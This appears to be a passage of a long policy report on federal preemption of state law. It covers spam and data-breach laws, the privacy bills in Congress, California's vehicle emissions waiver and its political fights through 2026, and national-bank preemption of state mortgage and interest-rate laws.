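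Spam archives are a poor guide to how retailers and other legitimate advertisers behaved, because they contain fewer of those companies' messages. Those companies may well have started honoring opt-out requests. The evidence also doesn't show that California's law would have worked better, since a spammer who ignores a duty to stop is unlikely to ask for permission first. Lawsuits by recipients might have made a difference, but researchers couldn't test this. Once the federal act applied, no state could require permission in advance, so there was no stricter state to compare with the rest.

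### How breach notification spread without a federal law

Researchers had much better evidence on data-breach laws because states adopted them in different years. California's breach-notification law, the first in the country, took effect in July 2003. It required companies to tell California residents when someone had stolen their unencrypted personal data.

The law became nationally important in early 2005, when ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, disclosed that identity thieves had posed as legitimate customers. It first notified about 35,000 Californians, as the law required. The thieves had obtained the same kind of data about people in other states, and after those states' attorneys general protested, ChoicePoint notified about 110,000 more people. Many states passed their own laws over the next two years. Alabama and South Dakota were the last states to do so, in 2018.

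Congress never passed a general law on data breaches. Members introduced a range of bills in 2007 after the retailer TJX disclosed a breach affecting at least 45.7 million card accounts, but none of any significance passed (Bellia 2009). Congress did later add a notification rule for medical data.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* that adopting a state disclosure law reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. They used consumers' identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission, and compared changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so, to separate the laws' effect from fixed differences between states and from national trends. An earlier version of the study, covering 2002 to 2007, found a reduction of only 2%, according to Schneier in *State Data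 Breach Notification Laws*.

The true effect could be somewhat larger, though the benefit still appears modest. A company that has to notify customers in one state often notifies them everywhere, as ChoicePoint eventually did, so people in states without a law also benefited and comparing states understates the effect. A notice may also prompt victims to report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which makes a law look less effective than it is.

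In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari objects to treating the laws as one policy. Some require companies to inform regulators or credit bureaus as well as consumers, some let victims sue, and they differ in how likely harm must be before a company has to send a notice. Kesari used identity theft reports going back to 2000 and synthetic control, a method that compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the law. Kesari aims to explain when the laws work, which researchers could not have studied if Congress had imposed one design in 2005.

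The result is a patchwork of state laws. Florida gives companies 30 days to notify residents of a data breach, Texas gives them 60, and a company with customers nationwide has to check fifty definitions of personal data. But the company can usually comply with all of these laws by notifying everyone by the earliest deadline and adding the details that particular states require. It pays legal fees to do this, but it does not face contradictory duties.

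### The case for leaving privacy to the states

In *Preemption and Privacy*, the law professor Paul Schwartz (2009) argued that Congress should not replace this kind of experimentation with a single privacy statute. He was responding to a coalition that wanted a national law and included companies that had once opposed privacy laws. His main reasons were that a general statute overriding the states would end experiments with rules for particular industries, and that Congress would find it hard to amend as technology changed. He thought Congress could still usefully consolidate state rules within a single industry, as it had in credit reporting, and that it had more options than a pure floor or a pure ceiling.

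His prediction about amendment has held up well. Gramm-Leach-Bliley is still the main federal law on financial privacy 27 years after Congress passed it, and CAN-SPAM still lets advertisers email anyone who has not opted out. A floor goes out of date as easily as a ceiling, but it lets states add protections, so California could add to Gramm-Leach-Bliley but not to CAN-SPAM.

Patricia Bellia, replying in the same journal, questioned whether the existing law really came from successful state experiments, and whether Schwartz should have deferred so much to the states on that basis. In *The Long-Term Promise of Privacy Federalism, Part 2*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2015) argued more bluntly for uniformity. He wrote that state experiments make sense when local regulators are responding to local conditions, but that consumer privacy on the internet has no local conditions. If it did, he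 argued, cities and school boards should write privacy rules too. He added that state legislatures routinely pass laws that violate the First Amendment or the dormant Commerce Clause.

A state can try out a rule even if, as Goldman rightly says, a stolen password does the same harm in Ohio as in Oregon. Other legislatures only need to be able to watch what happens. Breach notification worked this way only up to a point, because hardly any state waited for the results. More than forty states had passed a law by the time Romanosky and his colleagues published their estimate, so they copied California because the idea was popular and seemed sensible, without evidence that it reduced identity theft.

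### Would fifty privacy laws cost a trillion dollars?

The most prominent estimate of what state privacy laws cost comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors a single federal law and receives part of its funding from technology companies. ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) projected that privacy laws in all fifty states could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. The $1 trillion figure is based on annual costs of $98 billion to $112 billion, according to MediaPost's *Privacy Pastiche*.

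The model in ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) estimates how the earnings of a state's industries change when the state passes a privacy law. It also scores how restrictive each state's laws are for each industry. It estimates that California's law costs businesses in the state $46 billion a year and businesses elsewhere $32 billion, for a total of $78 billion. ITIF counts only out-of-state costs toward the $1 trillion in the title, because it regards them as the extra burden of having many laws instead of one.

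California's official assessment put the cost of initial compliance, such as building systems to answer customers' requests, at $55 billion for businesses there. Companies pay most of that once. ITIF says its own California figure agrees with the assessment, but its $46 billion recurs every year and comes to $460 billion over a decade. If ITIF's model overstates costs inside California by anything like the ratio between those totals, its figures for businesses elsewhere are probably far too high too.

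The projection was also based on little experience with comprehensive state privacy laws. When ITIF published it in January 2022, only California's was in force, and that law had taken effect in January 2020, shortly before the pandemic disrupted earnings across industries.

The trillion-dollar estimate would also be plausible only if each new law required a good deal of new work from businesses in other states, rather than letting them reuse what they had done for earlier laws. By June 2026, 22 states had comprehensive privacy laws, and people on both sides of the debate described most of them as variations on one model. Fitzgerald told Congress that most states operate under a common framework, which she blamed on lobbying by large technology companies. Crenshaw's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* (2026) called the same framework a bipartisan consensus that more than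 2,500 state lawmakers had supported. The similarity of the laws makes it cheaper to comply with each new one, but it also makes it harder to call the states independent experimenters.

The estimate leaves out the benefits of privacy laws. This matters less if a federal law would provide the same benefits, but to do that it would have to be about as strict as the state laws. In 2019, ITIF estimated that a single strict federal law would cost about $122 billion a year and a lighter one about $6 billion. By these figures, companies would save far more from leniency than from uniformity. Miller and Tucker's results for hospitals suggest the same.

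Complying with a patchwork of state laws still costs businesses money, though nobody has measured how much well. Small companies have to find out which laws apply to them, and states keep amending those laws. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, lists amendments in Virginia, Maryland, Connecticut, New Hampshire and Delaware, on subjects ranging from precise location data to facial recognition. Delaware's will require businesses to investigate the companies that receive their customers' data and document what they find.

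### How preemption helped to stall the federal privacy bills

Congress came closest to passing a general privacy law in 2022. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. The bill would have limited what data companies could collect and preempted most state privacy laws, with exceptions that included Illinois's biometric data law. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected that it did not guarantee the same protections as California's law. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible, had a separate objection, that its enforcement provisions were too weak.

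Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. It reused much of the earlier bill's text but changed how state laws were treated and let individuals sue immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Quinlan describes its preemption as very broad, covering even the Illinois biometric law. Axios' *Hill Republicans give federal data privacy another go* (2026) reports that the bill stalled over preemption and the right to sue. House Republican leaders also opposed it, and the committee canceled its vote in June 2024.

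The two disputes are connected. A state that lets its residents sue loses more from a ceiling than one that does not, and business groups that want a ceiling usually want to end those lawsuits too. A compromise on one issue can therefore lose a bill support on the other.

The latest general privacy bill is the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), which Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced in April 2026. It would override any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", a phrase the Free State Foundation (2026) quotes with approval. The airline statute uses similarly broad wording. In an analysis for privacy professionals, IAPP expects the bill to displace state consumer privacy laws, data broker registries and possibly some industry-specific laws.

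The bill's effect on breach notification is unclear. At a hearing in June, Representative Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bill would invalidate state laws on breach notification, wiretapping and robocalls, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Committee staff had told reporters that they did not intend to displace breach-notification laws, S&P Global reported. As with section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, the text may not match that intention, because a state law on stolen personal data plausibly relates to a federal act on protecting personal data. A savings clause naming the breach laws would remove the doubt.

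The bill would give everyone the right to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of its sale, which would be new for people in more than half the states. But people in some other states would lose rights they have now. Maryland lets companies collect sensitive data only when strictly necessary for what the customer has asked for, and bans its sale. The federal bill would allow both with the customer's consent. Twelve states make companies honor a browser setting that opts people out of data sales on every site. The bill would instead have the Secretary of Commerce report within three years on whether such a setting is feasible. Enforcers would also have to give a company 45 days to correct a violation before suing.

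EPIC opposes the bill, but it supported the 2022 and 2024 bills, which also overrode state laws. Fitzgerald said EPIC disagreed with the preemption clauses in those bills but accepted them because most of the bills' rules were stronger than the states'. At least one leading advocate of state authority has therefore been willing to give up some of that authority in exchange for a strong enough federal rule.

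The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Financial Data Act* (2026), a companion bill for the financial industry, proposes a similar trade. It would turn the Gramm-Leach-Bliley floor into a ceiling. In return, banks would have to limit the data they collect, get consent before collecting or sharing sensitive data such as precise location, and delete a former customer's data on request. PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There's a Catch* (2026) describes this as a bargain between stronger consumer rights and a single national regime.

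Californians would gain some rights and lose others. For ordinary financial data, the bill keeps the federal rule that a bank may share the data until the customer objects, so it would end California's requirement that the bank get consent first. The preemption section has no start date and would presumably apply at once, before the new protections take effect. The consent rule for sensitive data would start one year after enactment, and the new duties to limit collection and delete data would start after two years.

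Neither bill is likely to pass. As of late August, LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) listed no progress on that bill beyond its referral to two committees. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive privacy law passing before the end of the year was "vanishingly small". Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama have passed comprehensive laws that take effect in 2027, and Vermont has passed a broader one that takes effect in 2028. Each new law gives another state's delegation in Congress a reason to oppose a ceiling.

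## What happened in auto emissions, where one state may exceed the federal rule?

The Clean Air Act bars states from setting emission standards for new cars, but it lets California apply for a waiver to set stricter ones and lets other states copy California's. This makes the federal standard a ceiling with an exception for one state. Congress created the exception in 1967, and administrations of both parties granted California's requests almost automatically until the state began to regulate greenhouse gases.

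### How the waiver works

California regulated car emissions before Congress did. A 1959 state law required health officials to set air quality standards and the vehicle controls needed to meet them. When Congress considered the issue in 1967, it at first leaned toward a single national standard, and California's delegation negotiated an exception. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), the delegation cited the state's severe local pollution and its earlier efforts to control it. Representative John Moss of California described the state as "a unique laboratory" whose control devices the whole country could use.

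Section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act bars states from adopting or enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles". States may still regulate how people use cars that are already on the road.

Section 209(b) contains the exception. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must waive the ban for any state that had adopted emission standards before March 30, 1966, and only California had. The state begins by determining that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective of public health and welfare as the federal ones. The EPA then holds a public hearing and takes written comments. It must grant the waiver unless it finds one of three faults:

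1. California's determination was arbitrary and capricious.
2. California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
3. The standards are inconsistent with section 202(a), the provision on federal standards, which takes account of technical feasibility, cost and the time carmakers need to prepare.

None of these lets the EPA refuse a waiver simply because it considers California's rule unwise.

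Congress added the words "in the aggregate" to the comparison of state and federal limits in 1977, according to the legislative history on CustomsMobile. California wanted a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides, which form smog, and was willing to accept a looser one on carbon monoxide, because engineers found it hard to reduce both at once. The package would have failed a test that compared each limit separately. When neither set of rules is stricter on every point, the amendment lets the state judge how they compare overall, and the EPA may reject that judgment only if it is arbitrary.

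Section 177 lets other states adopt California's standards without asking the EPA. A state qualifies if it has a federally approved plan for meeting national air quality standards. It must copy California's rule exactly and give carmakers at least two years' notice. The act also forbids states from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle" that differs from both the federal and Californian versions.

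A carmaker therefore faces at most two standards, however many states take part. But if a standard applies to a fleet average, the carmaker may still have to manage its sales state by state. A company that sells mostly small cars in California and mostly pickups in Maine could easily meet the required average in California and miss the same average in Maine.

By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40% of new cars and light trucks and 25% of new heavy vehicles, by California's own estimate. That share is too large for carmakers to treat the stricter standard as a minor local exception, and some design for it from the start.

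### Fuel economy, where no state may go further

Congress offered no such waiver for fuel economy, even to California. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 requires each manufacturer's new vehicles to average a set number of miles per gallon, and it bars state laws "related to fuel economy standards."

The federal standard for passenger cars was 27.5 miles per gallon in both 1990 and 2010. For six of those years, Congress forbade the Transportation Department to spend money on raising it. This is the kind of frozen ceiling that Buzbee warned about. Over the same two decades, the EPA and California each tightened their limits on smog-forming pollutants twice. The difference in preemption may explain only part of the contrast, because gasoline was cheap for much of the period and voters probably cared more about smog than about mileage.

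The two laws conflict over carbon dioxide. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8,887 grams of it, so a car that gets 27.5 miles per gallon emits about 323 grams per mile. The main way to lower a car's emissions per mile is to raise its miles per gallon, so a limit on carbon dioxide is very nearly a fuel economy standard. For this reason, carmakers argued that the 1975 law preempted California's greenhouse gas rules. Federal trial judges in Vermont and California rejected the argument in 2007, the first Trump administration adopted it in 2019, and the Biden administration withdrew it. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

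### What California adopted first

Many federal rules on car pollution began in California.

| Rule | First model year in California | First model year nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide | 1966 | 1968 |
| Limits on nitrogen oxides | 1971 | 1973 |
| Onboard systems that detect faulty emission controls | 1988 | 1994 |
| Limits on greenhouse gases | 2009 | 2012 |

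The best-known account of this pattern comes from Ann Carlson, a law professor who later ran the federal agency that sets fuel economy standards. In *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change* (2008), she counted at least nine rounds in which California adopted an ambitious standard and the federal government typically followed within a year or two. The later standards took longer to spread than the early ones.

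Carlson's main argument is that federal law itself enabled California to lead, whereas scholars usually describe a state as acting where the federal government has failed to. In her view, federal law made California a "super-regulator" by giving it a power that other states lacked, while national air quality standards put pressure on it to use that power. California then built the staff and expertise to write car standards. When it turned to greenhouse gases, it modeled the new rules directly on its smog rules. She argued that California would not have adopted the greenhouse gas rules without the federal law.

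She found a similar pattern in the Northeast. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act set up a commission of northeastern states to deal with smog that drifts across their borders. The states created a market in which power plants and other large polluters traded permits to emit nitrogen oxides, and emissions were at least 11% below the cap in each of the first four years. The EPA then extended the market to eleven more states, many of them in the Midwest and South. The northeastern states later reused its design for carbon dioxide.

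Carlson argued that this arrangement has an advantage over both a ceiling and an ordinary floor, because one state takes the risk of a rule that might prove too expensive while the rest of the country can wait for the results. In 1990, for example, California ordered large carmakers to make 2% of their 1998 sales there zero-emission cars. Batteries were not good enough, and in 1996 the state dropped the early targets. If Congress had adopted the same mandate in 1990, it would have made the mistake nationally. A ceiling without the waiver would have prevented both the mistake and the experience with electric cars that came from it.

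#### How much cleaner did the air get?

Carlson reports that between the mid-1960s and 1990, California's efforts led to standards that cut the hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides a new car may emit by more than 90%. The pollution people breathe does not necessarily fall as much, because old cars stay on the road for years and people drive more as cities grow.

Scientists led by Carsten Warneke reported in 2012 that measured concentrations of some vehicle-related pollutants in Los Angeles air had fallen by about 98% since the 1960s, although drivers there were burning roughly three times as much fuel.

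It is much harder to say how much of this the waiver caused. Pollution from cars also fell sharply in states that never adopted California's standards, because federal limits became stricter too. If California's example led to those stricter limits, the waiver helped clean the air in Texas as well as in Los Angeles. But in 1970, Congress went beyond California's requirements at the time by ordering cuts of about 90% in the main exhaust pollutants within roughly five years, though it later postponed the deadlines. Cleaner fuel and inspections of older cars also reduced pollution.

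Researchers can't compare states that had access to a stricter standard with states that didn't, because section 177 made it available to nearly all of them and federal rules soon narrowed the gap. There is strong evidence that California tried new rules first. It is plausible that the country would otherwise have had much dirtier air, but nobody has measured the difference.

### When a stricter state rule changes nothing

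A stricter state rule can also fail to reduce total pollution, if the federal rule is an average that each company must meet across the whole country. Suppose the federal government requires a carmaker's new vehicles to emit no more than 200 grams of carbon dioxide per mile on average, and the carmaker just meets that limit everywhere. States with half of its sales then set a limit of 180 grams. The company complies in those states, which brings its national average down to 190. It now has room to spare under the federal rule, so it can sell larger vehicles in the other states until they average 220:

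(180 × ½) + (220 × ½) = 200

The national total is unchanged. Economists call this leakage. In general, if a share *s* of sales falls under a state limit *L*, and the national average is *N*, the remaining vehicles may average (*N* − *sL*) / (1 − *s*). With 40% of sales in the strict states, the average elsewhere could rise to about 213 grams.

The best evidence on how large this effect might be comes from a study of the limits California adopted in 2004 under a law sponsored by Assemblywoman Fran Pavley. The limits would have required carmakers to cut greenhouse gases per mile by about 30% by 2016, and thirteen other states planned to adopt them. *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2009) simulated the American car market to estimate what would happen if these limits operated alongside the federal fuel economy average.

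Their model divides the country into states with the Pavley limits, which have 41.5% of the market in the central case, and states without them. Seven manufacturers choose the price and fuel economy of small and large cars and trucks in each region. Each maximizes its profit while meeting the federal average and, where it applies, the state one. Buyers choose among new vehicles, used vehicles and other goods, and owners keep old vehicles longer when their resale value is higher. The model finds the prices at which supply equals demand in each year from 2009 to 2020.

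In the first year, increases elsewhere offset about 80% of the fuel saved by new cars in the adopting states, and the figure stayed above 70% through 2020. Most of this offset came from new cars in other states, as in the example above. The rest came from used cars, because the limits made new cars more expensive, so people kept their old ones. In a simplified version with the first-year limit held constant, new cars in other states offset 71% of the savings and used cars another 9%.

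In the model, better technology did surprisingly little to reduce leakage. If California's rule led a carmaker to invent a more efficient engine, the carmaker could also use it in cars sold in Texas, but the improvement mostly gave the company more room under the federal average, which it used to sell larger vehicles. Leakage fell sharply only when more than 90% of the improvement in fuel economy came from inventions that a company could apply freely across its models. The economists thought 40% was a realistic share.

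Leakage also raised the policy's cost. Each gallon saved cost about 72% more than under an equivalent tightening of the federal standard. In the journal version, Goulder and colleagues (2012) estimated that avoiding a ton of emissions costs roughly twice as much as it appears to when one ignores the offsetting increases.

This is a serious objection to letting states exceed a federal rule, but it applies only if the federal average constrains carmakers and the rule lets them average across states. A company already doing better than the federal average gains nothing from additional room under it. In a later paper with Robert Stavins, Goulder found that a similar problem arises when the federal government caps total emissions, and that policies usually avoid it when they set a price on emissions or forbid averaging across states. In the example, regulators could count cars sold in the strict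 states separately and require the rest to average 200 grams. The national average would then fall to 190. Duties to report an incident or follow a safety framework do not involve an average, so doing more in California does not let an AI developer do less in Texas.

The 80% figure is also a prediction about a situation that never arose. In May 2009, the Obama administration promised to raise the national standard to roughly the level of the Pavley limits, and the states agreed to halt their separate effort. Goulder and his coauthors note that this largely avoids leakage between states. Their model treats the planned federal standard as fixed, while Carlson describes how California's rules change it. A state rule may lose most of its effect if it operates under a fixed federal average for ten years, but it can reduce emissions in every state if it leads the federal government to tighten that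 average after three.

### How the waiver became a political weapon

From 1967 until 2025, the EPA granted all but one of more than a hundred requests from California, many of them for minor amendments. The exception was the state's first request to limit greenhouse gases, filed in 2005.

The Bush administration announced that denial in December 2007 and published its reasons in early 2008. The EPA reasoned that carbon dioxide spreads evenly through the atmosphere, so California did not need its own limits to deal with conditions specific to the state. In 2009, under President Obama, the EPA reversed the decision. This time it considered whether California needed its own vehicle program as a whole, and concluded that it did because of the state's smog.

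Congress had not changed the statute in between. The law refers to the state's need for "such State standards", which could mean either the particular standards in the request or all of the state's standards together. The second reading fits better with the comparison "in the aggregate" in the same provision. But under that reading, smog in Los Angeles can justify a rule on a gas that doesn't cause smog, which critics understandably find unconvincing.

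The 2009 agreement settled the conflict for some years. According to the Congressional Research Service, California would treat cars that met the federal greenhouse gas standards as meeting its own, the EPA would grant a waiver for the state's next set of standards, and the carmakers would drop their lawsuit. A company could then design a single fleet for the whole country. Federal agencies wrote joint standards with California's participation, and the EPA granted the promised waiver in 2013.

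In 2018, the first Trump administration decided that the federal standards for 2022 to 2025 were too strict. California had agreed to accept compliance with the federal rules only if they stayed about as strict as planned, so weakening them would have brought California's own limits back into force. In September 2019, the administration withdrew the state's waiver for greenhouse gases, the first time the EPA had taken back a waiver. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW had already voluntarily agreed with California to keep cutting emissions, while General Motors and Toyota sided with the administration in court. The Biden administration restored the waiver in 2022.

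Carmakers plan new models several years ahead. Between 2008 and 2022, the federal government changed its answer on whether California could limit greenhouse gases from cars four times, counting the original refusal, each time under a different president. The waiver system limits the number of standards a company faces, but it did not give carmakers the certainty that companies usually want from a national law.

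Ohio and other states also challenged the exception itself. They argued that the Constitution requires Congress to treat the states as equals, so it could not give California a power that it denied to them. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the claim in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

#### The disapprovals of June 2025

In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the EPA granted a waiver for California's Advanced Clean Cars II rule, which would require all new cars sold in the state to be zero-emission by 2035. The industry's main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked Congress to repeal it. In a letter quoted in Inside Climate News' *Ignoring Federal Law, House GOP Targets California's Nation-Leading Vehicle Pollution Rules*, the group warned that the rule would raise car prices and reduce choice across the country.

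Under the second Trump administration, the EPA sent the waiver to Congress instead of starting the slow process of revoking it, which the first Trump administration had used. It submitted the waiver, along with waivers for two sets of truck standards, under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law for canceling recent agency rules. The act appeals to opponents of a rule because the Senate can pass a resolution of disapproval by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. After a disapproval, the agency also may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorizes it.

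The act applies only to rules, and California says that a waiver is not one. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate's parliamentarian had both reached the same conclusion. The House and Senate voted to disapprove all three waivers anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025. One of the canceled waivers let California limit heavy trucks' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to the local smog that led Congress to create the exception, so the dispute covered much more than greenhouse gases.

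California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had used a procedure that did not apply. The case was still pending in September 2026. The disapprovals remain in force unless a court overturns them, and a future president who favors California's rules could not simply restore these waivers as President Biden did in 2022.

### Where the waiver stands in late 2026

The EPA's authority to limit greenhouse gases from cars rested on a 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health and welfare. Once the agency made that finding, the Clean Air Act required it to set standards. In February 2026, the EPA repealed both the finding and the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. States and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court.

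After the repeal, section 209(a) still bars state emission standards for new vehicles, and it does not expressly make that bar depend on a federal standard for the same gas. If courts apply the bar even where no federal standard exists, states can regulate greenhouse gases from new cars only through a waiver, and without one the federal ceiling has become a moratorium. States can argue that Congress did not mean to preempt rules on a subject the EPA says it has no power to regulate. The repeal may also give the EPA a new reason to refuse waivers. If section 202(a) does not cover greenhouse gases, the agency can argue that state limits on them are inconsistent with that section.

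On June 12, 2026, the EPA (2026) sent Congress four more waiver decisions from earlier administrations. Three are the waivers for California's original greenhouse gas limits, its standards for model years through 2025, and its rules on lawn and garden equipment. The fourth is the 2022 decision that restored the waiver for the standards through 2025. The agency argued that the waivers were rules with national effects and that earlier administrations had broken the law by not submitting them. One dates from 2009, so Congress would be reviewing it 17 years after the EPA issued it.

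House Republicans introduced resolutions to cancel California's waivers. Jay Obernolte, who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, was among the sponsors of bills against them. His office argued for repealing the greenhouse gas waiver because it makes carmakers deal with competing standards and lets one state's regulators influence which cars companies build and sell nationwide. Supporters of a ceiling make the same complaint about California's AI law. For cars, Congress let other states choose whether to follow California, and about two thirds of them have chosen not to.

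California sued again. The EPA replied that the Congressional Review Act bars courts from intervening (Law360, *EPA Says Calif. Can't Stop Congress From Reviewing Waivers*). On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington granted California a preliminary injunction. She found that the state would probably succeed in showing that the waivers were orders deciding a particular case rather than rules (Mindock, 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*). She accused the agency of telling Congress that the waivers were rules "while ignoring any consequence" of calling them that (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). She also ordered the EPA to do what it could to restore the situation before June.

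The administration appealed on September 15. *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) also reported that Howell had made a similar ruling about California's rules on ships and harbor craft, and that the House still planned to vote to repeal those rules. An injunction against the EPA does not stop Congress from voting. If Congress passes a resolution and the president signs it, the courts will have to decide whether the disapproval is valid when the agency should never have submitted the waiver.

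A separate bill would change how California gets waivers. H.R. 10154, the Protect America from CARB Act, is named for the California Air Resources Board, which writes the state's standards. Representative James Gallagher, a California Republican, introduced it on August 27, 2026, and PolicyRisk's *HR10154* lists no cosponsors. According to Politico's *Republican bill would limit California pollution waivers* (2026), California would need approval from the Departments of Agriculture, Energy, Interior and Transportation as well as the EPA, so any one of the five could block a request. The bill would apply only to requests that California files after it becomes law. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January if it hasn't passed by then. The 2025 disapprovals will stand unless a court ruling or a new act of Congress reverses them.

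## What happened in banking, where federal regulators displaced state lending laws?

In January 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury Department bureau that charters and supervises national banks, ruled that those banks did not have to follow most state laws on mortgage terms. Congress had not voted on the question, and the OCC relied mainly on powers from the National Bank Act of 1864. Many states had recently passed laws against abusive mortgages, and lending to borrowers with poor credit soon grew very fast. By the end of 2008, about two million American mortgages were in foreclosure. Economists have since tried to estimate how much the ruling contributed.

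### Two kinds of charter

An American bank can get its charter from a state or from the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and can later switch. A state bank follows its state's laws. A national bank gets its powers from federal law but must still obey ordinary state law on matters such as contracts and property. The OCC's budget comes from fees on the banks it supervises, so it gains income when a large bank switches to a national charter.

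The test for when state law applies to national banks comes from *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996). A 1916 federal law let national banks sell insurance in small towns, but Florida barred most banks from selling it. When Barnett Bank bought an insurance agency in a small Florida town, the state's insurance commissioner ordered it to stop selling insurance. The bank could have obeyed both laws by selling none, but the Supreme Court ruled in its favor. The Court reasoned that Congress would not normally want a state to forbid or significantly impair a power that Congress expressly granted. States could still regulate national banks if their laws did not "prevent or significantly interfere with" the exercise of a bank's powers.

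The word "significantly" can be interpreted in many ways. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption in the Dual Banking System*, the OCC has taken a broad view in its rules of how much state law the National Bank Act displaces.

### How South Dakota's interest rules reached the whole country

Under a separate rule for interest rates, the National Bank Act lets a national bank charge the rate allowed by the state where it is "located". In the 1970s, the First National Bank of Omaha marketed credit cards to people in Minnesota. Nebraska let the bank charge 18% on balances below $1,000, but Minnesota's limit was 12%. Marquette, a Minneapolis bank that kept to the 12% limit, sued.

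In *Marquette v. First of Omaha* (1978), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Omaha bank was located in Nebraska, wherever its cardholders lived, and could therefore charge all of them the interest rate Nebraska allowed. The Court recognized that this might weaken other states' limits on interest, but said that any change was up to Congress.

Inflation soon made the ruling very valuable. By 1980, Citibank was paying more to borrow money than New York let it charge on many card balances. South Dakota had just repealed its limit on interest rates. Federal law then let a bank company open a bank in another state only with that state's permission, so South Dakota passed a law inviting Citibank in. Citibank moved its card business to Sioux Falls in 1981. Delaware passed a similar law that year, with no limit on card interest and a tax rate that fell as a bank's profits rose. Several other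 large New York banks set up there.

South Dakota had about 700,000 people, and its decision not to limit interest rates now applied to cardholders in every state. Other states had no say over the rates that a South Dakota bank charged their residents, whereas they had chosen to copy California's car standards. They could still limit what their own banks charged, but doing so mostly put those banks at a disadvantage. In 1980, Congress gave most state-chartered banks the same right to apply their home state's rates elsewhere.

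The arrangement had benefits too. A bank that can't charge enough to cover its losses on risky customers won't give them cards, so some people probably got credit they would otherwise have been refused. But each state lost the power to choose between cheaper credit and wider access to it.

Companies that were not banks later sought to use the same power. The law professor Arthur Wilmarth (2020) told a House committee that most national banks located their lending in states with few or no interest limits. He objected to an OCC rule that let anyone who bought a loan from a national bank keep charging the bank's rate. The OCC also adopted a rule that treated a bank as the true lender if its name was on the loan, even if a partner company ran the business. Congress canceled that rule in 2021 under the Congressional Review Act, the law it later used against California's car waivers.

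### State mortgage laws and the 2004 rules

Subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, often had terms that made them hard to repay or get out of. A prepayment penalty charges borrowers who pay off a loan early, for example by refinancing at a better rate. A balloon payment is a large sum due at the end of the loan. With negative amortization, the monthly payments don't cover the interest, so the debt grows.

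A 1994 federal law restricted such terms only on loans with very high rates or fees, and very few loans reached its thresholds. North Carolina passed the first broad state law in 1999. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) reports that by the start of 2007, 20 states and the District of Columbia had laws that went well beyond the federal one. Another eight states had passed laws that added little or nothing to the federal rules, in several cases to stop their own cities from going further.

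Georgia's law shows that a state can also go too far, though Georgia corrected its mistake within six months. The first version of the law took effect in October 2002 and let some borrowers sue the investors who had bought their loans, with no clear limit on damages. Rating agencies refused to rate securities that contained such loans, lenders began to withdraw, and the legislature narrowed the law in March 2003.

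Even so, on August 5, 2003, the OCC issued an order declaring that Georgia's law did not apply to National City Bank or its subsidiaries, which included the subprime lender First Franklin. The national rule followed in January 2004 and took effect on February 12. It exempted national banks from state limits on repayment schedules, interest, amortization and the size of a loan relative to the value of the home. It also covered escrow accounts, which brought the issue back to the Supreme Court twenty years later.

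The OCC's rule displaced state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's lending. This wording is broader than the *Barnett Bank* test of significant interference. For example, a duty to check a borrower's income is a condition on lending, but it may not significantly interfere with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption of State Law for National Banks and Their Subsidiaries* reported that state regulators, consumer advocates and some members of Congress questioned whether the OCC had the authority to go that far.

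The OCC still regulated national banks. Its rule barred them from lending based mainly on a home's foreclosure value without regard to the borrower's ability to repay, and its examiners inspected the banks. Supporters of preemption argued this was enough to prevent abuse, and that freedom from state law would encourage more lending to subprime borrowers. Ding and colleagues describe the federal approach as weaker than the strong state laws because it depended largely on nonbinding guidelines and on supervision the public could not see.

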